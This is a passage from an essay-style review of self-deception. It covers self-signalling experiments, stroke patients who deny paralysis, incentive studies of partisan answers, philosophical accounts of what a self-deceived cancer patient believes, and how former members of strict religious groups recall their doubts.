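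To allow for both possibilities, they distinguish a person's deep belief, which guides action but which introspection can't reach, from what the person says and from what the person then feels to be true. People learn about their deep beliefs and traits partly by watching what they do. Self-signalling can therefore make an act worth doing for what it indicates about oneself as well as for its result. The total value of an act *x* is

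*V*(*x*, *θ*₀) = *u*(*x*, *θ*₀) + *λ* Σ *v*(*θ*) *p*(*θ* | *x*).

*θ* is the hidden trait, such as the type of heart a student has, and *θ*₀ is its actual value. The first term, *u*, is the ordinary value of the result, here a painfully cold arm. The second term multiplies how good it would be to discover each possible value of the trait, *v*(*θ*), by how probable that value seems after the act, *p*(*θ* | *x*), and adds up the products. The number *λ* is how much the person cares about such news.

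Suppose that ten more seconds in the water would cause a student 3 units of pain, that a healthy heart would be worth 20 units of relief, and that *λ* is 1. If he takes his behaviour at face value, staying in might make him 70% sure that his heart is healthy, and coming out only 30% sure. That difference of 0.4 makes staying in worth 0.4 × 20, or 8 units of relief, which outweighs the 3 units of pain, so he stays in.

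Suppose he knows that he would stay in, whatever his heart was like. Staying in then gives him no evidence, so his confidence that his heart is healthy remains at 50%. But coming out would still seem like bad news, and might lower it to 20%. Avoiding that drop is worth 0.3 × 20, or 6 units, so he stays in anyway. Similarly, the doctoral student might get no comfort from saying that she will finish, yet be unable to say that she won't. *Protesting too much* describes such statements as ritualistic, and compares them with signals that every animal has to send because failing to send one would mark it as inferior.

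This would explain why self-deceivers can be so touchy, which biased reasoning alone doesn't explain. But the model assumes the hidden belief rather than providing evidence for it. It also assumes that one part of the mind acts on that belief and another has to judge from the outside. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec acknowledge that their equations could equally describe one person deceiving another.

They tested the model with 85 Princeton students, who judged whether each of 100 unfamiliar Korean characters looked more male or more female. The "right" answer was whatever most earlier participants had chosen. The students then went through the characters again in a different order. This time, before seeing each character, they guessed whether it would look male or female, and then judged it as before. Every correct guess or judgement earned two cents. The three best students in each group also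 won $40, for accurate judgements in one group and for accurate guesses in the other.

A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. The second choice could make winning seem more likely without making the guess more accurate.

| What the student did the second time | Prize for judgements | Prize for guesses |
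|---|---|---|
| Kept the first judgement, which matched the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Changed the judgement to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed the judgement, so that it no longer matched the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Kept the first judgement and admitted a wrong guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |

The third row shows how often students changed their minds for no self-serving reason. They changed their minds in favour of their guesses more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the group where the prize was for judgements and 14.8 in the group where it was for guesses.

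The 20 moderately biased students became more confident after a judgement that confirmed their guess. The 30 most biased students confirmed about three-quarters of their guesses, compared with the half expected by chance, and did so quickly, but this did not make them more confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that these students had some awareness of what they were doing and kept doing it without being convinced.

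That may be right, but nobody measured the students' awareness, and carelessness could also explain the results. Repeating the answer one has just given is quick and easy, and students who could win $40 only by guessing well had just two cents at stake in each judgement, so they had less reason to look carefully. Carelessness would increase the second row of the table, reduce the third, and produce fast answers that people had little confidence in. The most biased students had been the most accurate in the first round, which suggests that they weren't careless by nature, but they hadn't yet heard about the prize.

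### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

After a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, some patients insist that they can lift the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who still deny the paralysis after failing to move, or who claim that they did move. This condition, called anosognosia, occurs in 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*.

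Some of these patients behave as if they had registered the problem. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that some avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb, and that others approach tasks in a way that allows for the paralysis while still denying it. A person with two good arms lifts a wide tray by its ends, so a patient who reaches for the middle with one hand is using fairly specific information about the paralysis. Such behaviour is much more like the shipowner steering visitors round the rotten planks than sweating is.

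*Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patients responded to targets while distracting words appeared. Words connected with paralysis slowed them down compared with healthy people, but neutral words didn't. This is weaker evidence, because doctors and relatives had presumably been telling the patients that they were paralysed, and such words might upset them even if they believed none of it.

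In 1995 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran reported a more direct sign in a woman who denied that her left arm was paralysed. He ran cold water into her ear, which stimulates the balance system and sometimes relieves this kind of denial for a while. She then said that the arm was paralysed and had been for several days. Hours later she denied it again. She had apparently been storing information about her paralysis while she was denying it, though she might instead have worked out from her condition that it hadn't just started.

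So some patients probably retain the truth. Whether they are deceiving themselves depends on why they can't use it. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes rival explanations. Weinstein and Kahn thought that the patients were unconsciously defending themselves against a catastrophe. Relatives told them that patients who denied their paralysis had often coped with earlier troubles by denial too. But relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysed arm may find it easy to remember other denials. Other researchers think that patients lack the sensations that would tell them the limb is weak, or actually feel it moving. Another explanation is that the stroke has damaged the brain's normal process of comparing intended movements with actual ones.

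The condition mostly follows damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. Losing the use of the right arm is at least as distressing for most people, so a wish not to be paralysed can't be the whole explanation. Strokes on the left often damage speech, which makes denial harder to detect, but brain damage must still explain much of the denial, and motives may only add to its effect.

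Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe another stroke patient, who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When asked whether a target was present, he took a long time to say no if there wasn't one, presumably because he was searching for it. If there was a target on his left, he also said no, but much faster, about as quickly as he detected targets on his right. Some part of him had evidently found the target and stopped the search. This is better evidence than a skin response, because he could control both his answer and how long he searched. But he had nothing to gain by denying the target was there, so the case shows that a person can register what he denies, but not that anyone does this because of a wish.

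### Paying partisans for correct answers

Researchers can also give people more to lose by denying a fact and see whether they stop denying it. They have done this most often with political facts, because supporters of rival parties give very different answers about topics such as unemployment and inflation.

Some of these answers can't be sincere. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, but about 15% of Trump voters chose it, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Most of these Trump voters were probably showing support for their side, without deceiving themselves or anyone else.

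In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and his colleagues found that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported that year that incentives also reduced party differences in answers about the economy. They concluded that partisans often gave answers that flattered their party even though they had less flattering information or could have inferred it.

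If partisans' answers differ less when they are paid to be right, that doesn't show whether they already had the information or could only infer it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 partisans give a false answer that flatters their party, but only 60 do so when paid to be right. Perhaps 20 of them knew the truth all along. But the result would be the same if 40 of them had no idea, chose the flattering answer when unpaid, and guessed at random between two answers when paid, because half of the 40 would then be right by luck.

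Paying people to admit ignorance helps to separate these groups. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 60 cents, someone who would be tossing a coin should take the 60 cents, while someone who knows should answer. When Bullock and his colleagues paid for both, the gap fell by about 80%, compared with about 60% when they paid only for correct answers. It seems that many partisans who didn't know the answer had knowingly given whichever one favoured their party, so they were concealing their uncertainty rather than hiding a truth from themselves.

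Payment doesn't always work so well. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let people look for information before answering, and found that incentives narrowed the gap only modestly. The money also didn't make people less inclined to choose sources that favoured their own side. They would hardly have chosen those sources if they had secretly known that doing so would cost them the bonus.

A partisan who switches to the right answer when paid for accuracy may not have believed it. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still guess that the researchers will use those figures to mark his answer, and give the official number to earn a dollar.

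## What a self-deceived person can be said to believe

Researchers could know how a person would answer, act and sweat in any situation and still disagree about what she believed. Dr Androvna, the cancer specialist who denies that she is ill but writes a will and farewell letters, is a good test case. Porcher (2012) quotes Rorty's full description of her in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*. She ignores or misdescribes symptoms that even the most junior premedical student would recognise as signs of late, incurable cancer, and she deflects friends who try to discuss her condition. The will is out of character, since she is young and not rich, and has never been one to plan her finances.

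### Denying it without believing the denial

On Robert Audi's view, Androvna sincerely avows that she is well but doesn't believe it. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen describe Audi's own example, Ann, who is dying of cancer and knows enough medicine to recognise the signs. Nobody has told her that the disease is terminal, and she has avoided getting a prognosis from her doctor. She talks about recovering and about long-term plans, but without full conviction, and she often becomes depressed or anxious afterwards.

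Audi can explain why a person's words and conduct conflict, but an avowal explains little besides the words. Van Leeuwen's businesswoman says that her failing company is recovering, and she also borrows money on that assumption. If Androvna refused treatment because she saw no need for it, a readiness to say that she was well wouldn't explain the refusal.

Tamar Gendler's *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007) offers a state that can explain more of what self-deceivers do. Gendler thinks that they pretend, in the sense of imagining or making believe. Androvna would imagine that she is healthy so vividly that it felt like believing it, and she would act on the fantasy in many situations, often while believing that she was ill. That could explain why she refuses treatment. But people who pretend normally keep track of what is real. A child who serves a mud pie doesn't eat it, and if he did, we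 would start to wonder whether he was pretending. The more Androvna risks by acting as if she were healthy, the harder it is to tell her pretence from a belief.

Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think that the self-deceiver is mistaken about her own mind. Androvna believes that she has cancer, but she also believes, wrongly, that she believes she is well. The true belief guides what she writes in her will and her letters, and the false one makes her denials sincere. People can be wrong about their own attitudes, but the belief that one is well and the belief that one believes it overlap. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel points out that believing something and believing that one believes it involve many of the same habits, such as being ready to say "I believe that I'm well". So someone who wrongly believes that she believes she is well already has a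 small part of the belief that she is well.

On all three views, Androvna believes the truth about her cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that she is then hardly deceived, and resembles someone who merely avoids thinking about a truth she accepts. The philosopher Longeway calls such avoidance escapism. Audi, Gendler and Funkhouser make the opposite objection to Mele's view, that someone who wholeheartedly believed she was well would be deluded rather than self-deceived.

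### Suspicion and changing confidence

Mele thinks Androvna believes that she is well and also that there is a significant chance she isn't. Paul Noordhof doubts that the first belief could last long alongside the second. That seems too pessimistic, since people believe many things they are only 70% sure of.

Porcher has a better objection. If suspicion is a separate attitude from belief, Mele has added another kind of mental state, which he wanted to avoid. If it only means that Androvna is less than certain she is well, her confidence must still be above 0.5 for her to believe it. Porcher thinks someone that confident wouldn't write the will and the letters.

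He draws his conclusion from the will too quickly. Suppose that Androvna's will costs £300 to draw up and that dying without one would cost her family £10,000. She should then write it if she thinks the chance of dying soon is above 3%. The letters are better evidence, because few people say goodbye to their friends over a small risk. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, proposes defining self-deception by an unwarranted degree of conviction instead of an unwarranted belief, which would help Mele here. On this definition, if Androvna's symptoms made it 95% likely that she had cancer and she thought it 60% likely, she would be deceiving herself without believing that she was well.

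Androvna's confidence might also keep changing. Chan and Rowbottom describe a husband who is confident that his wife is faithful but loses that confidence when he meets evidence against it. In his despair, he realizes how much he wants her to be faithful. He then dwells on signs of her love and becomes more confident than the evidence warrants. Similarly, when Androvna is writing to an old friend, she could expect to die, and when a colleague asks how she is, she could expect to live.

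In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe a person's overall attitude. We couldn't say what Androvna believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither illness nor health. She could also be of two minds at once, for instance if she told a friend on the phone that she was fine while signing her will. Porcher adds that a belief explains nothing if it comes and goes with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers each change of belief from the behaviour alone. But Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, describes two mechanisms that could produce the changes, and if we could tell in advance what would raise or lower Androvna's confidence, we could predict what she would do.

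### Fear on a glass floor

Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic or habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air. He believes the floor will hold him but reacts as if he were about to fall.

The idea of alief fits the man on the glass floor because so little about him conflicts with his belief that the floor is solid. Schwitzgebel, who is otherwise sceptical about alief, agrees that he believes this. The man trembles, but he doesn't draw the conclusions that someone who thought the glass was about to break would draw, such as that the other visitors are in danger.

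If Androvna only flinched at the word "tumour", that might be an alief. But she has to reason both to write a will, which means working out who should get what after her death, and to deny her illness, which means finding another explanation for each symptom. Gendler also holds that beliefs, unlike aliefs, change in response to evidence. By that test, Androvna's denial looks less like a belief than whatever is guiding her as she writes the will.

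The test itself is doubtful because, as Schwitzgebel points out, habits often respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks towards it without thinking. But sincere judgements can be very slow to change, especially when they are tied to a person's politics. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* similarly argues that the states we ordinarily call beliefs meet such standards only imperfectly.

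### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks that the question "Does she believe it?" sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. Someone who has only some of these tendencies is in a state of in-between belief, and it isn't quite right to say either that he believes the ice is thin or that he doesn't.

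A person can believe something without acting as a believer normally would, if another motive explains the difference. A skater may believe that the ice is thin but not warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Androvna's denial of her illness would also be compatible with believing she is ill if she were only keeping up appearances at a party, but she denies it to herself as well.

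Schwitzgebel compares self-deceived people to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print a dissertation. Similarly, Androvna's lawyer could say that she believes she is dying, while a colleague trying to get her to have a scan could say that she doesn't. Anyone who wants to be accurate has to say which of her tendencies fit the belief and which don't.

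Porcher recommends this description for self-deceivers in general, and Funkhouser (2009) reached a similar view about those whose conduct seriously conflicts with what they say. Sophie Archer thinks neither needed to give up on ordinary psychology, because it already has words such as "hope", "suspicion" and "anxiety". Androvna hopes she is well and suspects she isn't, but so does any patient waiting for test results, and most of them aren't deceiving themselves.

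Schwitzgebel also has a moral reason for his account. He sincerely says his family matters more to him than his work, yet he leaves home early, comes back late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. If sincerely judging something true were enough to believe it, he could be too easily satisfied with himself. When his wife asks whether he really believes family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of".

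### Questions, bets and surprise

Philosophers have mostly argued over these views by asking which one best describes cases like Androvna's. One could also ask what she would do next. Suppose a friend questions her closely. Then someone offers her an annuity that costs £10,000 and pays £500 a year for life, so she would need to live another 20 years to get her money back. Finally, a colleague tells her that a scan shows advanced cancer. The table gives the responses we would most naturally expect from her on each view.

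| View | Close questioning | The annuity | The scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere avowal (Audi) | She keeps saying that she is well, perhaps without much conviction | She declines it | She is distressed but not surprised |
| Pretence (Gendler) | She denies it vividly, but may falter if asked to stop and think what is really true | She may buy it if she is absorbed in the fantasy | It breaks the spell, but she isn't really surprised |
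| False belief about her own belief (Funkhouser, Fernández) | She says that she is well and that she is sure she believes it | She declines it and can't give a good reason | She is surprised mainly by how little it surprises her |
| Suspicion (Mele) | She says that she is well but may admit to some doubt | She hesitates, and might buy it at a lower price | She is somewhat surprised |
| Shifting confidence (Chan and Rowbottom) | Her answer depends on what has just happened | She buys it on a good day | She is astonished on a good day and hardly surprised on a bad one |
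| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | It depends on her particular tendencies | It depends | It depends |

These tests would be hard to interpret. Someone who fully expected the diagnosis could still be horrified to hear it. Asking Androvna a question or offering her a bet may also create a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

The last row of the table illustrates the common complaint that in-between belief redescribes the conflict without explaining it. Schwitzgebel himself calls his account "superficial", because he identifies a belief with a pattern of behaviour and experience. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts this with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. Timothy Schroeder and Peter Carruthers have objected that Schwitzgebel neglects what we could learn from science about why the pattern holds together.

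Schwitzgebel replies that science doesn't yet offer anything better, and that there may be no single thing in the brain behind everything we call belief. He also imagines a future brain scanner finding the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in the brain of a woman called Andi. If asked, she would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Most people would say that she doesn't believe the stored sentence. So finding a record of the truth in Androvna's brain wouldn't prove that "deep down" she believed she was dying, because the record would also have to affect what she did and felt.

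This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a hidden fact about the brain would settle what Androvna believes. It doesn't explain why the truth influences her letters but not her answers to her friends. For that we still need a cause, such as suspicion, changing confidence or information that affects only some of her decisions. In-between belief is compatible with all of these. We can use it to describe Androvna while we look for the cause, and it gives us reason not to expect the cause to be a single, clear-cut belief.

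### Knowing without believing

Androvna's friends might say that she *knows* she is dying, even if they hesitated to say that she believes it. Most philosophers, however, hold that nobody can know something without believing it.

In 1966, Colin Radford challenged the view that knowing something requires believing it, using a case retold by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010). An exam asks Kate for the date of Queen Elizabeth's death. She feels that she is guessing, but she correctly writes 1603. She seems to know the date, though it sounds odd to say that she believes it. In Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's own example, Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but he drives towards it anyway the next day and the day after. His wife could reasonably say, "You know the bridge is closed." Their paper *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011) presents five such cases, along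 with survey evidence that many other people share their intuitions.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Ben can get the answer right, so he knows that the bridge is closed. But he doesn't reliably act as if it's closed when he drives, plans his errands or decides how much time to allow, so he only partly believes it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the traditional view that knowing requires believing. They argue that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, in the sense of having a standing belief she need not be aware of. When they worded their questions to bring out this sense of "believe", people's answers fitted the traditional view. The dispute is therefore partly about which sense of the word matters. Rose and Schaffer require only a standing belief, while Schwitzgebel wants the belief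 to show throughout a person's life.

If Schwitzgebel is right, some self-deceivers could know the truth without falling into the static paradox, since someone who knows that she is ill but only half believes it doesn't have two contradictory beliefs. Androvna is a harder case than Kate or Ben because she gives the wrong answer when asked, while Kate gives the right one and Ben would too. Whether Androvna knows that she is ill depends on whether she can still get it right. If she plans her letters around the time she has left, she is using the truth, and it is reasonable to say she knows it. If she would recognise the same symptoms at once in a patient but could not do so in herself, however much depended on it, then she has lost the capacity because of her motive. And if she only suspects that she is ill, she doesn't know it on anyone's account.

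### What people mean by self-deception

Audi and Mele also disagree about whether somebody who never acquires the false belief counts as self-deceived. Both have claimed to describe the everyday idea of self-deception, so Isern-Mas and Hannikainen's experiments bear directly on their dispute.

In the first experiment, 160 people read versions of Mele's stories, including the ones about Beth and Sid, and rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that each was a case of self-deception. Ratings were about 14 points higher when the character ended up with the false belief, 8 points higher when the character had believed the truth beforehand, and 6 points higher when the character intended to mislead herself. The false belief mattered most, as Mele would expect, but people didn't require it, which fits Audi's view.

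Even stories with none of these features scored above the midpoint on average. Perhaps people use the term very loosely, or perhaps the stories did not work as planned. When told that the character did *not* want to make herself believe something, participants still rated her wish to do so at 68 out of 100.

The second experiment, with 304 people, varied the cause of the mistake. Ratings were about 10 points higher when the character had a motive than when the mistake was due to an accident, such as missing photographs, but only 5 points higher than when certain photographs happened to catch her eye.

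These averages could have concealed two camps, one agreeing with Mele and the other with Audi. To check for this, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen had 110 people in the third experiment answer yes or no to 48 stories each, and tested whether each person seemed to be applying a strict definition or adding up features. Adding up features fitted clearly better for 45% of them and a strict definition for 12%, while neither fitted clearly better for the rest. A second statistical test also favoured adding up features. Most people therefore don't seem to belong to either camp, though the evidence about many individuals is inconclusive.

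For ten of the participants, the best description was a score made up of four features, each of which counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

score = 3.58 × false belief acquired + 2.33 × intention + 2.13 × bias + 1.47 × earlier true belief − 5.70.

The probability that these ten people would call someone self-deceived is e^score / (1 + e^score), which is 0.98 for a person with all four features. Suppose that Androvna is as Audi might describe her, but also intends to mislead herself. She believes that she is ill and treats the evidence in a biased way, but she never comes to believe that she is well. Her score is 0.23, which gives a probability of about 0.56.

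## Leaving a group and recovering old doubts

People who have left a religious group sometimes describe their former selves much as philosophers describe Dr Androvna. They say they prayed, preached and defended the group for years but always knew deep down that it was wrong. If they are right, they can tell us what self-deception is like from the inside. But they are recalling what they believed years ago, and may now have reasons to remember it differently.

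The hardest groups to leave are high-demand groups, such as convents and strict sects, which claim most of a member's time, relationships and beliefs. Researchers call leaving a religion deconversion. *Deconversion* (Streib, 2012) lists five elements: losing religious experiences, doubting or denying beliefs, criticising the group on moral grounds, suffering emotionally, and withdrawing from the community. These needn't happen together, so a person may doubt for years and still attend every meeting.

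### From first doubts to a new identity

For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role. Ebaugh was a former Catholic nun, and her interviewees included other ex-nuns as well as ex-doctors, ex-convicts and divorced people. She found that they typically went through four stages. They began to doubt the role, looked for alternatives, reached a turning point that triggered the final decision, and then built a new identity as an "ex" that still took account of the old role.

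Ebaugh studied exits, so her four stages describe people who left. Others presumably had the same first doubts, considered the alternatives and stayed. According to Krueger (2019), she found her participants by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others they know. Friends who left the same convent may have settled on similar stories about it.

Streib and his colleagues compared 129 leavers in the United States and Germany with 1,067 current members of the groups they had left, using questionnaires filled in between 2002 and 2005. They also interviewed 99 of the leavers at length. Only 29 of them had given up religion altogether, while 33 had a private faith or were exploring new beliefs on their own, and 37 had joined a different religious organisation.

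In both countries, leavers were more open to new experiences than members. On the part of a personality test that measures this, American leavers averaged 46.9 and American members 38.6. That is a large difference, because most people score within about six points of the average. German leavers, but not American ones, were also less emotionally stable and less satisfied with themselves than members were.

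Some of the leavers had grown up in a faith and slowly become independent of it. Others wanted a stricter religion than their own church, or had spent their lives moving from group to group. Streib calls the most painful kind of story "debarred from paradise". These people had usually joined as adolescents or young adults, hoping that the group would heal an earlier trauma or protect them from loss, and they left bitterly disappointed. They had the most to lose by doubting, so they should have been the most tempted to deceive themselves. They also wanted to tell others what had happened to them, which gave them a stronger motive than most to reinterpret the past.

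### Doubts on a shelf

Former Mormons often say they kept their doubts on a "shelf" until it broke. In *The Broken Shelves*, Wright (2021) traces the image to a 1983 biography of Camilla Kimball, whose husband was president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Kimball put religious questions that troubled her on the shelf. When she looked at them again, some had answers, some no longer seemed important, and some went back on the shelf.

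Kimball wasn't deceiving herself when she set questions aside, because she knew about them and meant to return to them. Nobody can settle every question at once. But this method can badly mislead someone who reconsiders the questions only one at a time.

Suppose a member is 95% sure that her church's teachings are true, or odds of 19 to 1. Over the years she comes across ten independent problems, each twice as likely to arise if the teachings are false. The first problem halves her odds, which leaves her about 90% sure, so she reasonably carries on. If she then sets it aside and judges the second problem starting from 95% again, she ends up at 90% again. She can do this ten times and never feel less than 90% sure. If she had counted the problems together, five would have lowered her confidence to 37% and all ten to less than 2%.

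Like the shipowner who gave bad reports half weight, this woman has never worked out the answer, so she has none to hide from herself. If something makes her consider all ten problems together, she may lose her faith in an afternoon. She may then feel that she had known the answer for years, although she had known only about each problem and not what they implied together.

Wright read stories that ex-Mormons had posted on Reddit between 2015 and 2020. Several described doubts building up slowly until one more was too many, which fits the idea that people who leave a group recover old doubts. Many others said their faith had collapsed suddenly, almost always because they had learned something new about Mormonism, so they may have had no old doubts to recover.

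Some groups teach members to fight doubts as soon as they arise. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied people subjected to "thought reform" in communist China, wrote in 1961 of the "thought-terminating cliché", a stock phrase used to cut off an argument. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, uses the term "thought-stopping" for praying or chanting to drive out a doubt. But a person has to notice a doubt before trying to drive it out, and trying not to think about something often fails. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, and they thought of one more than once a minute. Thought-stopping is therefore more likely to keep people from following up a doubt than to keep them unaware of it.

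Members also hide doubts they are well aware of. Hinderaker and O'Connor analysed 50 accounts by former Mormons and found that leaving was usually a long process of drawing away from the faith and coming back to it. During this time, members concealed their doubts and their intention to leave. This concealment is closer to Ketman than to self-deception. It could still help others to deceive themselves, because a member who sees only confidence in those around her may conclude that the fault is hers.

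### What releases the doubts

*A Faithful Journey* (2022) describes a German couple, called Gudrun and Werner in the paper, who grew up among the Jehovah's Witnesses and left in 1977. As an apprentice, Werner made a friend outside the group and began to prefer moped rides to meetings. Then he met Gudrun, who was devout, and through her and her friends he became fully involved again. After the Witnesses' prediction that the world would end in 1975, the couple argued about the group's teachings, and Werner ordered books critical of them.

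Gudrun called herself "the convinced one" and argued against him. But she remembered sensing that it was over when she held the first of the books, before she had read it. She said the scales fell from her eyes when she read it.

Gudrun told this story in 2003, 26 years after they left. If she remembered it correctly, she reacted to the book before she could have learned anything from it. She may have suspected all along that her beliefs wouldn't hold up if she considered the criticism fairly, which would explain why a believer might avoid critics. Or she may have reacted to what the book implied about Werner, since a husband who orders such literature is unlikely to come back to the faith. She also said that she had still been thinking "this is the truth".

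In *Grieving the Living*, former Jehovah's Witnesses described how leaving had damaged their sense of belonging and self-worth. Those whom the group had expelled tended to find it harder to build a new identity than those who had chosen to leave. For *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people who had left strict religious groups in Finland and who described fear, guilt and grief. A friendship outside the group makes leaving easier because it gives a doubter somewhere to go. Anonymous forums also make it less risky to voice doubts, and the ex-Mormon forum that Wright studied had more than 194,000 subscribers.

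Someone who voices doubts once leaving becomes easier may have been hiding them from herself or only from others. She may also be looking at the evidence properly for the first time, like the shipowner who has to put his own children on board. Doubts that follow a betrayal are just as ambiguous. Many of the ex-Mormons on the forum said the church had lied to them about the polygamy of its founder, Joseph Smith. Someone who believed the teachings because she trusted her teachers, and then finds that they lied, has a new reason to question everything they taught her, whether or not she had doubted any of it before.

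Old beliefs can also affect people after they leave a group. Former cult members in *Being in-between* said that whenever they criticised the group's ideology, they strongly felt they would be killed for it. Their fear resembles that of the man who trembles on a glass floor he believes is solid. If such a fear doesn't prove that a former member still believes, then a moment of doubt doesn't prove that a devout member secretly disbelieved.

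### "Deep down I always knew"

Hindsight can make former members remember more doubt than they had, just as it can make people who look up an answer feel they already knew it. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported in 1975, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, if they thought an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they really had.

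People also adjust their memories of what they used to be like. Hayward, Maselko and Meador (2012), in *Recollections of Childhood Religious Identity and Behavior*, used a long-running Rhode Island survey that asked the same adults about their childhoods more than once, about ten years apart. According to Patheos' *Recollections of childhood religion* (2012), 25% changed their answer about whether they had been religious as children, but only 10% changed their answer about whether they had regularly gone to church. Their memories of having been religious tended to shift towards how religious they were as adults, but changes in their memories of churchgoing were unrelated to whether they attended church as adults.

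Nobody asked these people about their faith when they were children, so we can't tell which of their recollections was right. Some may also have changed their idea of what counts as being religious. Still, the difference suggests which parts of an ex-member's story to trust most. "I stopped giving money in March" is safer to trust than "I had stopped believing by then", and "I never really believed" is the least safe of the three.

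Werner's account of leaving the Witnesses changed as he got older. In 2003 he described himself as a rebel whom his wife, Gudrun, had tied to the group, and he took most of the credit for getting them out. In his third interview, in 2018, he described leaving as a joint decision, announced in a letter they wrote together. Both accounts could be accurate about the events. *A Faithful Journey* suggests that he had come to think better of Gudrun, and if so, his feelings about her in old age influenced how he described their departure 41 years earlier.

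Ex-members also learn from each other how to tell their stories. Wright found that people on the forum used the same words and phrases, including the broken shelf, and that reading about other people's doubts often gave them new ones. Someone who learned about the shelf only after leaving may sincerely say they had one.

### The dispute over ex-members' testimony

Some sociologists distrust former members much more generally. Bryan Wilson argued in *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994) that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat an apostate, someone who has renounced a faith, as a reliable witness. He thought apostates needed to justify themselves and so rehearsed an "atrocity story" in which the group had tricked or forced them into joining.

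Massimo Introvigne, another sociologist, reports supporting figures in Bitter Winter, a magazine he edits. He surveyed former members of the esoteric group New Acropolis in France. Among those who had been in contact with anti-cult organisations, 80% thought the group had brainwashed them, compared with 6.7% of the others. The organisations may have taught them to think so, but people who already felt brainwashed would also have been more likely to seek out such organisations.

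Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, tested Wilson's claim against two court cases between groups and their former members. They found that most of what the former members said was credible and that current members often lied. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they refute a blanket rule against listening to one side. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared 105 former members of new religious groups with 176 current ones and found the former members' answers no less consistent.

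This dispute is mostly about what groups did, such as how they treated members or raised money, which other witnesses and documents can often confirm. A court has much more trouble checking what a witness privately believed ten years ago. A former member can therefore be very reliable about the group's conduct even if she is unreliable about her own state of mind.

Wilson's argument also doesn't quite fit people who say they always knew. An apostate who wants to excuse himself would do better to say the group fooled him completely, because admitting he knew makes him partly responsible for what he did as a member. This makes the admission somewhat more believable. But some people would rather seem cowardly than gullible, and saying "I always knew" protects their reputation for intelligence.

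### Records made before leaving

Diaries, letters or interviews from before a person left could settle part of the question, because hindsight can't alter them. They would need to be private, since a diary that the group's leaders read shows only what its author wanted them to see. Ideally, they would also date from before the person was thinking of leaving.

Surveys have begun to provide such evidence on a larger scale. Streib and Chen (2024), in *Predicting deconversion*, note that the original study could compare leavers with members at only one time, whereas later analyses could use repeated surveys. According to Universität Bielefeld's *Deconversion*, an analysis published in 2025 included 502 people who had answered more than once. Those who later left had already scored lower on every measure of religiosity and been less convinced that their religion's texts and teachings were true.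 In the National Study of Youth and Religion, an American survey, teenagers who expressed more doubt at the start were more likely to have given up their religious identity by young adulthood.

So many leavers are right that their doubts began early. But they admitted those doubts on a questionnaire while they were still members, so they weren't hiding them from themselves. To find hidden knowledge, researchers would need someone who gave a confident answer in private but behaved as if it were false, for example by secretly saving enough money to live outside the group.

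The surveys also suggest that belief usually fades gradually. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* reports that British mothers, when asked whether they believed in God, often moved between "yes" and "not sure", or between "not sure" and "no", but seldom went straight from "yes" to "no". Most of them were not in high-demand groups, where members may have to keep professing belief until they leave.

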